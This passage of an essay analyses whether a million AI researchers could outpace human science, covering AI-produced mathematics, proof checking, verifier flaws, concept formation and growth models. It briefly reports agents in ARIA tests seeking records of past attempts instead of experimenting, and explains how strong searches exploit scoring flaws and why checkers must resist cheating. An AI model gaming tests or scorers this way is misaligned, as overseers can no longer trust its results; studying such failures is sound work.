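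TheZvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that solving the ten problems it announced in August would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices of an existing model. But such figures may leave out failed attempts, and companies choose which successes to announce. The Erdős benchmark avoids this by reporting results for every conjecture in its set. Its attempts cost $300 each and 3 percent succeed, so each solution costs about $10,000.

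Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If so, a solution that costs $10,000 now would cost about $10 in five years. The same money would then pay for about a thousand times as many attempts. More attempts would help only with problems the model has some chance of solving.

Other results may have needed much more effort. OpenAI announced in September that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. The company said this took about 88 hours, plus 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Two mathematicians who were working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI used their ideas and then spent about $15 million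 on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations, according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

On present evidence, the model's ability mostly determines which problems it can solve, and extra attempts add some problems near the limit of that ability. This fits the earlier calculation that better judgement at each step can extend a search further than adding many more searchers can.

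### Checking the 722 manuscripts

The system behind the October release produced results faster than people can check them. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and people have to check the rest.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. All three failed because of one sign error. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction that depended on it. The company also revised 14 more. These 17 manuscripts make up about 2 percent of the release, but that is weak evidence of how many errors remain, since few experts had read the rest by then.

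Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. If he is right, the release has a far higher proportion of good candidates than the one in a million in the earlier example. When most proofs are correct, a verifier with a modest false-positive rate lets through only a few bad results for each hundred good ones.

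Manuscripts also have to be judged for relevance. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and considered seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician found it overwhelming just to read the summaries, which fill about 40 pages. Some manuscripts are so badly written that specialists can't follow them.

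First Proof tests AI systems on unpublished research problems with known solutions. In its first round, AI systems confidently offered proofs of all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable. The systems' confidence therefore did not reliably indicate which proofs were correct. In the second round, AI systems produced at least one solution that passed review for seven of the ten problems.

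Adamczewski and Bloom report that the second round needed 30 expert referees for 39 submissions, with two or three for each. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need about 1,400 to 2,200 referee reports. If a million AI researchers each wrote one paper a month, their papers would need at least 24 million reports a year. According to Scientific American, the project brought its referees together at Harvard for two days to speed up a process that usually takes half a year or more per proof.

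Lean moves most of this work from the referee to the writer. If AI researchers write their own proofs in Lean, a population twice as large can formalise twice as many proofs, and computers can check them. The fourth premise therefore largely fails in this part of mathematics, because testing can grow along with the supply of ideas.

### What a proof checker leaves open

A Lean proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean. A mathematician must still confirm that this statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out in its report on OpenAI's August results.

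Mismatches between a formal statement and the original problem are common enough to cause trouble. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran an AI system on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems. The system settled nine statements from seven problems, but only four of those problems were clearly solved. For the others, the statement covered only part of the problem or a variant of it, or the original wording was ambiguous.

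OpenAI's two most famous claims have similar difficulties. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs.

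On 26 October, OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, which would settle part of another famous problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the Lean code proves a weaker kind of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. Both sides could accept every line of the code and still disagree about what it has achieved.

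A proof can also be correct without being new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that the model had found existing solutions that he had missed. Finding forgotten solutions is useful, but it doesn't take the field further. Scientific American reports a milder version of this complaint about the August results, two of the most exciting of which experts found had used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

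Checking novelty means searching the literature, which AI systems can do well. Judging importance is harder to automate, because mathematicians often learn how important a result is only when others start to use it.

### Ideas that someone has to carry out

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. Researchers have to carry out an idea to learn whether it works, and may still disagree about the result.

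In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, expert reviewers rated a language model's ideas for research on language processing as more novel than those of human experts. The reviewers didn't know which ideas came from people, and no one had yet tried the ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether this advantage would last once the ideas were carried out. They recruited 43 researchers and gave each a randomly chosen idea from either a person or the model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source.

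Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their initial advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. This suggests that reviewers had at first overrated some of the AI ideas. In the blinded review in *IdeaTaste*, the AI proposals also scored lower than human papers, with the largest gap on expected success.

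These are averages, so a very large number of AI ideas could still include a few outstanding ones, but someone would have to identify them. Carrying out a million ideas at 100 hours each would take 100 million hours, or a year's work for 50,000 people. The first study used a model from 2024, and newer models may judge their own ideas better.

AI researchers could carry out ideas themselves. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both sets of results. A check on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

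Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. Still, the study separates the ability to run experiments from the ability to judge what they establish. A million agents that can write code and run experiments can test far more ideas than people can, but if they misjudge the results, they will produce many unreliable conclusions. People would then have to check those conclusions, and experts' time would again limit the field.

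### When a search finds the verifier's mistakes

A verifier that works well for a small search can fail for a large one. Suppose a scoring program has a flaw that gives a perfect score to one worthless candidate in 100 million, while one candidate in ten billion deserves a perfect score. A search through a million candidates will probably find neither kind, so it will pick the best of the ordinary candidates, which the program scores correctly.

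A search through a trillion candidates will find about 10,000 worthless ones with perfect scores and about 100 good ones. If the searchers choose among these at random, they will pick a worthless one 99 percent of the time. The scoring program has not changed, but its flaw was too rare to matter until the search became this large.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. The problem gets worse when a search learns from its scores. A system that varies its highest-scoring candidates will soon produce many variations of any candidate that exploits a flaw in the scoring, so these may spread through the population long before a blind search would have found the flaw. A better model can also make the problem worse, since the skill that helps it find good solutions also helps it find errors in the scoring.

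The fourth premise is therefore stronger than it would be if tests were merely scarce. Adding searchers can lower the quality of the top-ranked idea, even when the search also finds better ideas than before. The damage depends on how often candidates score highly by mistake compared with how often they deserve to. If most of the candidates with perfect scores had been good, the larger search would have been safe.

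Researchers can limit the damage with a second verifier that has different flaws. In the example, an independent check that rejects 999 in 1,000 worthless candidates would leave about ten of them alongside the 100 good ones. The second check can be much slower than the first because it examines only the top-scoring candidates. AI researchers could also search the verifier for errors before anyone relies on it.

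Proof checkers can be protected against cheating. Adamczewski and Bloom used one designed to withstand deliberate cheating, and ran it separately from the agents' own computers. But Lean checks only what a person has asked it to check, so a strong search can still exploit an error in the statement of a problem. In fields that rely on human reviewers, the danger is work that looks convincing but is wrong. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the First Proof team, says AI errors are unlike those of any person who understood the terms. Reviewers used to human mistakes may therefore miss them.

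### Research taste where tests are scarce

A field that can test only a few ideas has to choose them well. Suppose searchers can test only one idea and pick the one they judge best. If judged and actual values are normally distributed with correlation r, the typical value of the chosen idea is r times what perfect judgement would achieve.

In the earlier example, the human field screens 20 million candidates a year. With perfect judgement, it would typically choose an idea 5.3 standard deviations above average. With r = 0.5, it chooses one about 2.7 standard deviations above average. A million AI researchers screen 530 billion candidates, about 26,000 times as many, but their judgement is worse (r = 0.3), so they choose an idea only about 2.1 standard deviations above average. They would need an r of about 0.38 to match the people, and with an r of 0.5 they would reach about 3.5.

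Research taste also includes choosing the question. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work discovering the right statements is often much harder than proving them. Similarly, according to a newsletter from Anthropic (2026), most modern research consists of working out what the question is.

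AI systems may already do some of this. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI could have thought of some of the questions in the October manuscripts, because those questions are so specific or go against what experts believed. The mathematicians suspect the model posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not respond to a question about this, and no study has tested how good the model's choices were.

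The fourth premise therefore holds much better in some fields than in others. In programming and in mathematics with formal proofs, a larger population can test what it proposes, so adding researchers extends the search as far as the model's ability and the accuracy of the checks allow. In drug development, choosing better candidates to test matters more than proposing more of them. If one candidate in 100 works, 1,000 trials yield ten successes. If AI researchers could predict which candidates will work well enough to raise that proportion to one in 20, the same number of trials would yield 50.

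## Whether recombination can produce new concepts

The fifth premise of the bounded-reach argument is that recombination stays within the concepts people already have. If so, a million AI researchers could try every combination of known ideas and never arrive at a concept as new as energy or the gene once was. Such concepts matter a great deal because they give later researchers new things to combine.

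### The claims behind the abstraction barrier

This limit is the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues combine three claims in their account of it:

- Current models learn mainly from the products of human thought, so they learn human concepts.
- Computation alone can't supply new basic concepts, because that takes an agent with experiences who can connect symbols to physical reality.
- A new concept is useful only if it improves predictions about the world, so someone has to test it there.

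If the only problem were that models learn from what people have produced, developers could solve it by training them differently. The need to test ideas limits the speed of research for people as well as AI systems. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first confirmed its prediction about the bending of starlight during an eclipse in 1919. A million AI researchers would also have had to wait for an eclipse to test that prediction. Only the claim about computation implies a lasting limit on AI systems that people don't share.

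### What Lerchner argues

The claim about computation comes from Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper about whether AI can be conscious. Lerchner argues that people form the concept of red by experiencing many red things and isolating what they have in common, and that a computer's symbols refer to such concepts only because someone assigned them that meaning. The same series of voltages could represent a melody or a list of share prices, depending on who reads it. He concludes that computation presupposes a conscious being and therefore can't create one.

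He considers the objection that clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups of similar items, already form concepts. In his view, such a group is only a dense region in a mathematical space and becomes a concept only for someone with the relevant experience.

This claim is about what a concept is, and it doesn't settle what an algorithm can find. Suppose an algorithm sorts stars by colour and brightness and picks out a small group that are white but very faint, which astronomers call white dwarfs. If nobody had noticed them before, the algorithm would have found something new, whether or not it had any experiences. Astronomers could then name and study the group.

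Lerchner also points out that a computer simulation of photosynthesis makes no glucose. The comparison fits research less well, because a computer that works through every step of a proof does produce a proof. He accepts that AI can simulate the rules for recombining concepts "flawlessly", and he describes highly capable general AI as a tool without feelings. He could therefore be right about consciousness even if AI systems discover a great deal. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, trace his claims to earlier critics such as John Searle, and their conclusions also concern consciousness.

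Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues more directly for a limit on discovery. He starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to basic principles, followed by logical deduction. Zahavy thinks AI has mastered finding patterns in data and is quickly getting better at deduction, but he argues that it lacks a mechanism for abduction, which means proposing a new hypothesis to explain the facts. His main example is general relativity, which Einstein developed with few observations to find a pattern in.

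The example is good evidence that finding patterns in observations is not enough. But a language model can propose hypotheses when asked, so the dispute is about how often it proposes good ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes discoveries as bold guesses that are mixed with false claims on a fairly small frontier of conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it. If this is right, a large population could make such jumps by guessing often, provided it had a reliable verifier.

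### A model trained on texts from before Newton

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as developers use today, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. The model would have no concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

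The model in the thought experiment probably couldn't come up with general relativity, but nobody alive before Newton could have either. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, 228 years before general relativity. In between, mathematicians worked out the geometry of curved spaces, physicists found the laws of electricity and magnetism, and astronomers measured Mercury's orbit precisely enough to see that Newton's theory didn't fully explain it. The model lacks these observations as well as the concepts, so it would have to make up for more than two centuries of other people's work by reasoning alone.

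A fairer comparison would give a population of AI researchers the same starting knowledge and as many researcher-years as people had, and let them run experiments and keep their results. They could then reach relativity in many smaller steps. One of the earliest would be calculus, which Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed independently. The barrier would be real only if the population got stuck at a step that people took.

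### Tests with models trained on old texts

Researchers can run part of this experiment by training a model only on texts from before a certain date, then testing whether it can make discoveries that people made later. Prompting a modern model to respond as if it were in the past isn't enough, because its training data includes later events. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) concludes that training from scratch on old texts is the only method guaranteed to keep later ideas out.

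The largest such model described so far is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from English texts published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing whether models like it can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity. They report no results for either test.

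One experiment tested whether models trained on pre-1931 texts could learn to program, which no text of that period describes. Each model received a few example Python programs and had 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One model, talkie, received a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests that it had some grasp of inverse operations. Larger models did better, but all the models trained on pre-1931 texts did far worse than models trained on the web.

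These models are also weak in general. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM from texts published between 1700 and 1913. They compared several models on multiple-choice school science questions. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | Latest texts | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
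|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7 percent | 23.9 percent |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3 percent | 27.9 percent |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 percent | 35.6 percent |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 percent | 51.6 percent |

Some questions may assume knowledge that people didn't have at the time, which would lower the older models' scores. Even so, a model that scores little better than chance on school science would probably fail to discover relativity whether or not the abstraction barrier exists.

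Success would also be hard to interpret, because later facts can get into the training texts through modern introductions, footnotes and misdated documents. Despite filtering, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A model trained on even a short modern note about relativity might appear to discover it.

GPT-1900 comes closest to a test of discovery. Its developer trained versions of it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, including radioactive decay and the radiation that hot objects emit. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later version did better. But choosing the puzzling observations is part of the discovery, and a person who already knew the explanations had chosen them for the model. The physics models build on *GPT-1900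 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, whose training, according to its description, included physics texts from up to 1905. Max Planck had published his explanation of heat radiation by 1901, so those texts may have included it. The developer has since started a separate series that uses only texts from before 1900.

Another approach is to hide what a problem is about. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model with 20 billion parameters on five pairs of rival explanations, three from history and two invented. The model had to pick the one that reinterpreted the facts, such as Einstein's account of relativity rather than Hendrik Lorentz's. It was right 87 percent of the time when it could see the names and 48 percent when it couldn't, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. It seemed to be remembering the history instead of judging the explanations. But on relativity it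 was right every time even without the names, perhaps because it recognised the physics. The model was small, and five pairs are very few.

*InquiTree* (2026) tested agents on research tasks from 30 papers. All but one of the models did worse on papers published after their training data ended. This also suggests that models rely on memory, though the newer papers may have been harder.

ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds research, has tested agents on finding the hidden rules of simulated worlds, where memory would not help them. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments. Such tests avoid the problems of old texts, but people write the hidden rules, so an agent may need only familiar concepts to find them.

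None of these tests settles whether AI can form new basic concepts. A convincing test would need a model about as capable as today's best, with a way to gather evidence and no knowledge of the discovery it is meant to make.

### Whether calculus was a combination of earlier ideas

The barrier also depends on what counts as a new concept, which can be made more precise by comparing ideas with vectors. The span of a set of vectors is everything you can reach by adding them together in any amounts. A person who can move only north, south, east and west can reach any point on flat ground, but would need a new direction, up, to reach a point above it. On this comparison, AI systems can explore the whole span of human ideas, but only people can add a new direction.

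Calculus is hard to classify as either a recombination of existing ideas or a new concept. Before Newton and Leibniz, Pierre de Fermat could find the slopes of many curves, Bonaventura Cavalieri could find areas by treating shapes as made of very thin slices, and René Descartes had described curves with equations. Newton and Leibniz developed general methods for finding slopes and areas, and used the fact that each operation reverses the other. The result can look like a combination of existing parts, which would help explain how two people found it independently. But mathematicians had not previously had a general way to use the rate of change at a single instant, which is now one of the central concepts of calculus.

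The theory of natural selection took more than combining existing ideas. Charles Darwin knew that breeders change animals by choosing which ones reproduce, and he had read Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food supply. But he also had to see that selection could happen without a breeder. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had also read Malthus, arrived at the same theory.

Relativity also involved dropping an assumption. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Lorentz explained a puzzling experiment on light by supposing that objects shorten as they move through the ether, a substance that physicists thought filled space. Einstein's theory didn't need the ether. Adding vectors has no equivalent of dropping an assumption, so the comparison leaves out some of the ways people form new ideas. An AI system can at least try this, for example by going through a theory's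 assumptions and asking what follows if each one is false.

Some successful discoveries are clearly combinations. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024) split each of 51 chemistry papers into a research background, the ideas that inspired it and the resulting hypothesis. A system based on language models then largely rediscovered the main innovations of many of the hypotheses, even though the papers came out after the models' training data ended. The papers were from leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, so recombination can produce important work. The test doesn't show whether a new basic concept can arise this way, because it treats every hypothesis as a combination from the start.

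### Why the choice of ingredients matters

Whether an idea is a combination depends on what counts as an ingredient. If the ingredients are the 26 letters and a space, every English text is a combination of them, including the first statement of natural selection. If they are the symbols of formal logic, the same is true of every formal proof. With ingredients this basic, every new concept is a combination, so the claim that AI systems can only recombine sets no limit on the concepts they can produce.

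The fifth premise has to be a claim about what searchers can find. There are about 10^143 possible texts of 100 letters and spaces, so the million agents in the earlier example, with 530 billion checks a year, could never find a new theory by trying letters at random. If the agents combine whole concepts instead, they have far fewer combinations to search but may leave out the idea they need. The premise holds if the new concept isn't a short combination of familiar ones and nothing guides the searchers towards it.

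### How a combination can become a concept

Researchers can shorten such a search by naming a useful combination and treating it as a single ingredient, as in Gwern's proposal to store interesting pairs. For example, speed is the rate at which position changes, and acceleration is the rate at which speed changes. Once acceleration is a single concept, Newton's second law is just "force equals mass times acceleration." Someone who had to spell out every limit and ratio would be much less likely to think of the law.

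The reduction in search time grows quickly with the length of the combination. Suppose a theory combines nine of 1,000 ingredients in a particular order. A blind search would have 10^27 sequences to try, which would take the million agents about two million billion years. Now suppose the theory consists of three useful groups of three. The agents could first check the billion possible groups, name the best 1,000, and then try every sequence of three from the 2,000 old and new ingredients, which adds eight billion checks. The whole search would take about six days, as long as they recognised all three groups as useful before they had the theory.

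A critic could object that a name for a combination of existing concepts is only an abbreviation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar objection about human learning. In *Learning incommensurate concepts*, Clatterbuck and Gentry describe his argument that if concepts are definitions and all learning consists of testing hypotheses, nobody can learn a radically new concept. To test a hypothesis about what a concept means, a learner must already be able to think the definition.

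This argument also applies to people, which is a problem for the bounded-reach side. If people do form new concepts, the argument must contain a mistake, and AI systems may be able to learn in the same way people do. Clatterbuck and Gentry describe learning processes that change which features a learner uses to compare things, so that things that once seemed unrelated come to look alike. Weiskopf (2020), in *The origins of concepts*, also describes ways of learning concepts that are not built from earlier ones.

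Training a neural network also changes the features it uses, so training could in principle produce new concepts in this sense. But developers usually stop changing a model's parameters once they release it. An AI researcher that runs on such a model can write down a new concept and use it, but the concept will affect the parameters of a later version only if someone trains that version on it.

### Learning without human examples

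Some AI systems don't learn from human examples. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi and played against itself. A neural network suggested moves, a search looked ahead to find better ones, and the network then learned from the results. By repeating this cycle, AlphaZero became better than any human player. Chess programs often advance the pawn at the edge of the board in the middle of a game, and grandmasters have learned from them to do the same.

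This plan recombines moves that the rules already allow, but it was new to many players as a strategy. A system can therefore go beyond human strategies by searching over something more basic, such as legal moves. That was practical in chess because the rules fix the possible moves and determine who has won. A biologist looking for a new concept of disease has no such list of options and no quick way to tell which is best.

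Developers of language models now use some of the same methods. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often include practice on artificial tasks with automatic feedback, have started to use as much computing power as the initial training on human data, or more. This weakens the claim that models learn only what people have written, but the models still start from human text, and people design many of the tasks. Genewein and colleagues think that overcoming the barrier may require systems that form concepts directly from sensor data and test them by acting in the world.

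### Deutsch's universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. Similarly, a computer with a few basic operations can run any program if it has enough time and memory. An AI might think faster or remember more, but people could use computers to make up the difference, so in his view there would be no ideas that only an AI could grasp.

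The same argument counts against a limit that applies only to AI. Deutsch holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including those in a human brain. With the right program, a computer could therefore form whatever concepts a person could. This leaves open whether any existing model has such a program.

Deutsch's claim about people is also harder to establish than his claim about computers, because someone with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program step by step without understanding what it does. Even if Deutsch is right, time still matters. A mathematician reading one line every ten seconds would need more than 3,300 hours to read the 1.2-million-line Lean proof mentioned earlier. Universality therefore supports bounded reach only if people have unlimited time.

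### What a population could do despite the barrier

Genewein and colleagues think their point about very large populations could hold even if the barrier kept every individual system near human level. Much research needs no new basic concept, and neither did most of the new drugs in Teng's study.

People could also supply the missing concepts. In the earlier example of a field with 100,000 ingredients, adding one concept creates about five billion new triples. A million AI researchers could screen them all in three and a half days, while the human field would need 250 years.

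## What speed, duplicated work and accumulated results change

The bounded-reach premises mostly describe a search as a single round in which a fixed population examines combinations of a fixed set of ingredients. Real research takes many rounds, and each starts with more knowledge than the last because researchers build on one another's results. AI researchers may also finish each round much faster than people do.

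### Why speed is different from numbers

Some discoveries depend on earlier ones. If a chemist needs the product of one reaction to start the next, hiring a second chemist won't let the next reaction start early. If each discovery takes a month, a chain of ten takes ten months, however many researchers work in parallel. Researchers who did everything ten times as fast would finish in one month.

A larger population of researchers can shorten a round by finding the next step sooner. If one researcher would take 100 years on average to have the right idea, 100 independent researchers would take about a year, and a million would take less than an hour. But someone still has to write the idea down and check it, so every round has a minimum length. Once a population is large enough to reach that minimum, only faster work can shorten the round further.

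*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) asks when a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build human-level AI. It similarly argues that extra resources speed up a project more when it has several approaches to try at once than when it has to solve its sub-problems in order.

A large population of researchers can sometimes make up for slow experiments by running many at once, but it has to run far more of them. If a project took 12 one-month experiments, each with two possible results that determined the next experiment, one laboratory would need a year. A population could finish in a month by running every experiment that might be needed, but that would take 4,095 experiments instead of 12, and each further step would roughly double the number. This also works only if no experiment needs a material or device that an earlier one produces.

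### The limit that waiting sets

Suppose a share w of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, and researchers do everything else v times as fast. The whole project then goes

1 / (w + (1 − w) / v)

times as fast. If experiments take 10 percent of the time, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and thinking 100 times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking can't make it more than ten times as fast. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the same calculation to argue that a single bottleneck can hold back AI systems that improve themselves.

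The limit matters for the standard of superintelligence described earlier, which requires an AI system to outperform a large human field in at most a tenth of the time. If the field spent one of its ten years waiting for experiments, infinitely fast AI researchers would still need that year and would only just meet the deadline. If it spent three years waiting, they would miss the deadline at any speed.

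AI researchers might do better by running different experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour on designing the most useful experiments. The AIs could also reuse old data or replace some experiments with simulations. If such methods halved the waiting in the first example, the limit would rise from ten times to twenty. But Genewein and colleagues point out that even purely digital researchers would have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results.

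Waiting times also vary between fields. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* models fields from cancer treatment to software design, and finds that the gain from AI depends mainly on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the slowest field does not limit overall progress, since mathematics can advance quickly while medicine waits for trials.

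### The idea production function

Growth economists describe how research becomes progress with an idea production function. A common version is

new ideas per year = α × S^λ × A^φ,

where S is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of ideas and α is a constant. Economists can't count ideas directly, so they usually estimate A from productivity.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast. If it is below 1, they produce ideas less than twice as fast because some of their work overlaps, which is the "stepping on toes" effect mentioned earlier. Past ideas make new ones easier to find if the exponent φ is above 0, and harder to find if it is below 0. A constant number of researchers can sustain steady percentage growth only if φ is at least 1.

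The table compares two ways of supplying a million times as much research labour. It shows how many times faster ideas would appear at first with each, if nothing had to wait for experiments.

| λ | A million times more researchers | A thousand times more researchers, each a thousand times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | about 32,000 | about 178,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | about 32,000 |
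| 0.25 | about 32 | about 5,600 |

Speeding up researchers helps more than adding researchers, because it adds no one who might repeat the same work. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress only 1,000 times as fast, while the same researchers working a million times as fast would make progress a million times as fast.

The formula can also be used to compare a million AI researchers working for one year with 50,000 human experts working for ten. If both groups start with the same knowledge and the same α, the one with the larger S^λ multiplied by time gets further, whatever φ is. The AI population is 20 times as large but has a tenth of the time. At human speed, it gets further only if 20^λ is more than 10, which requires λ to be above about 0.77. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume 0.75, so on their value the AI population would get slightly less far than the human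 experts. If the agents worked at ten times human speed, they would get further at any λ above 0.

### Whether copies duplicate less than people

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a value of 0.75, which they take from earlier work. Economists find λ hard to measure because progress slows both when researchers duplicate work and when ideas become harder to find, and the data don't clearly separate the two causes.

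A λ based on human researchers may also be wrong for copies of an AI system. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent duplication comes from a fall in researchers' average ability. The most able people tend to enter research first, whereas extra copies of a model are as able as the first. If avoiding this fall in ability halved the gap between 0.75 and 1, λ would be about 0.88, and a million times more researchers would make progress about 178,000 times as fast instead of 32,000.

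A new copy can also start with everything another copy has recorded, including its code and failed experiments, which should reduce accidental repetition. But copies also tend to propose the same ideas, which lowers λ. So λ could be higher or lower for copies than for people, depending on how well operators divide up the work.

Using any such value for a million-fold increase is also risky. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an alternative in which progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. They set it to match the usual formula with λ = 0.75 for small changes from today's numbers. But with a million times more researchers, progress is only about 11 times as fast under the logarithmic formula, compared with 32,000 times under the usual one. We can't use evidence about small increases to determine which formula is right for very large ones.

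### Epoch AI's analysis of parallel work

Even with a low λ, the usual function allows any rate of progress if there are enough researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a 2026 report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that this is implausible. A robot factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many engineers join it, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

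Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once. The limit depends on "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing work and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If a project can use only 10,000 agents at a time, a million agents will finish it no sooner than 10,000 would, though the rest can work on other projects.

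The ceiling can rise as technology improves. Trammell considers what this would mean once AI systems do all the research that improves AI:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, it has no effect, and the usual models still apply.
- If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but less quickly.
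- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising.

Trammell expects copies to be much easier to coordinate than people, which could raise the ceiling sharply when AI takes over research. But this would be a one-time gain, and a fast-growing population could reach the new ceiling too. Trammell gives no values for λ, for the height of the ceiling or for how fast it rises, and says that researchers have barely studied the question. He concludes that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion in AI progress, but won't necessarily do so.

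He proposes measuring the limits by giving larger and larger populations of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT faster to train, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The experiment would show at what population size extra agents start mostly repeating work or getting in each other's way.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence on φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They estimated that the effective number of researchers worldwide had grown about 20-fold since 1930, while the rate of technological progress had stayed roughly constant. The average researcher was therefore contributing much less to growth than in 1930.

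Their most famous example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad gives similar examples from other fields. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

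Genewein and colleagues reply that an 18-fold increase, which took people more than four decades, would be much easier with artificial researchers. A company could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by taking computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Even with the same budget, growth in effective compute would allow 18 times as many copies in a little over a year.

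This reply works only if the population keeps growing. If research goes ten times as fast, ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast. On the Moore's law figures, the number of researchers would have to rise 18-fold every 4.3 years to keep up that pace, or roughly double every year. For technology as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold to fit a century of progress into a decade, which is also close to doubling every year. Their conservative forecast is that effort will grow fivefold each year, enough for more than 300 years of progress at today's rate, before allowing for delays from experiments.

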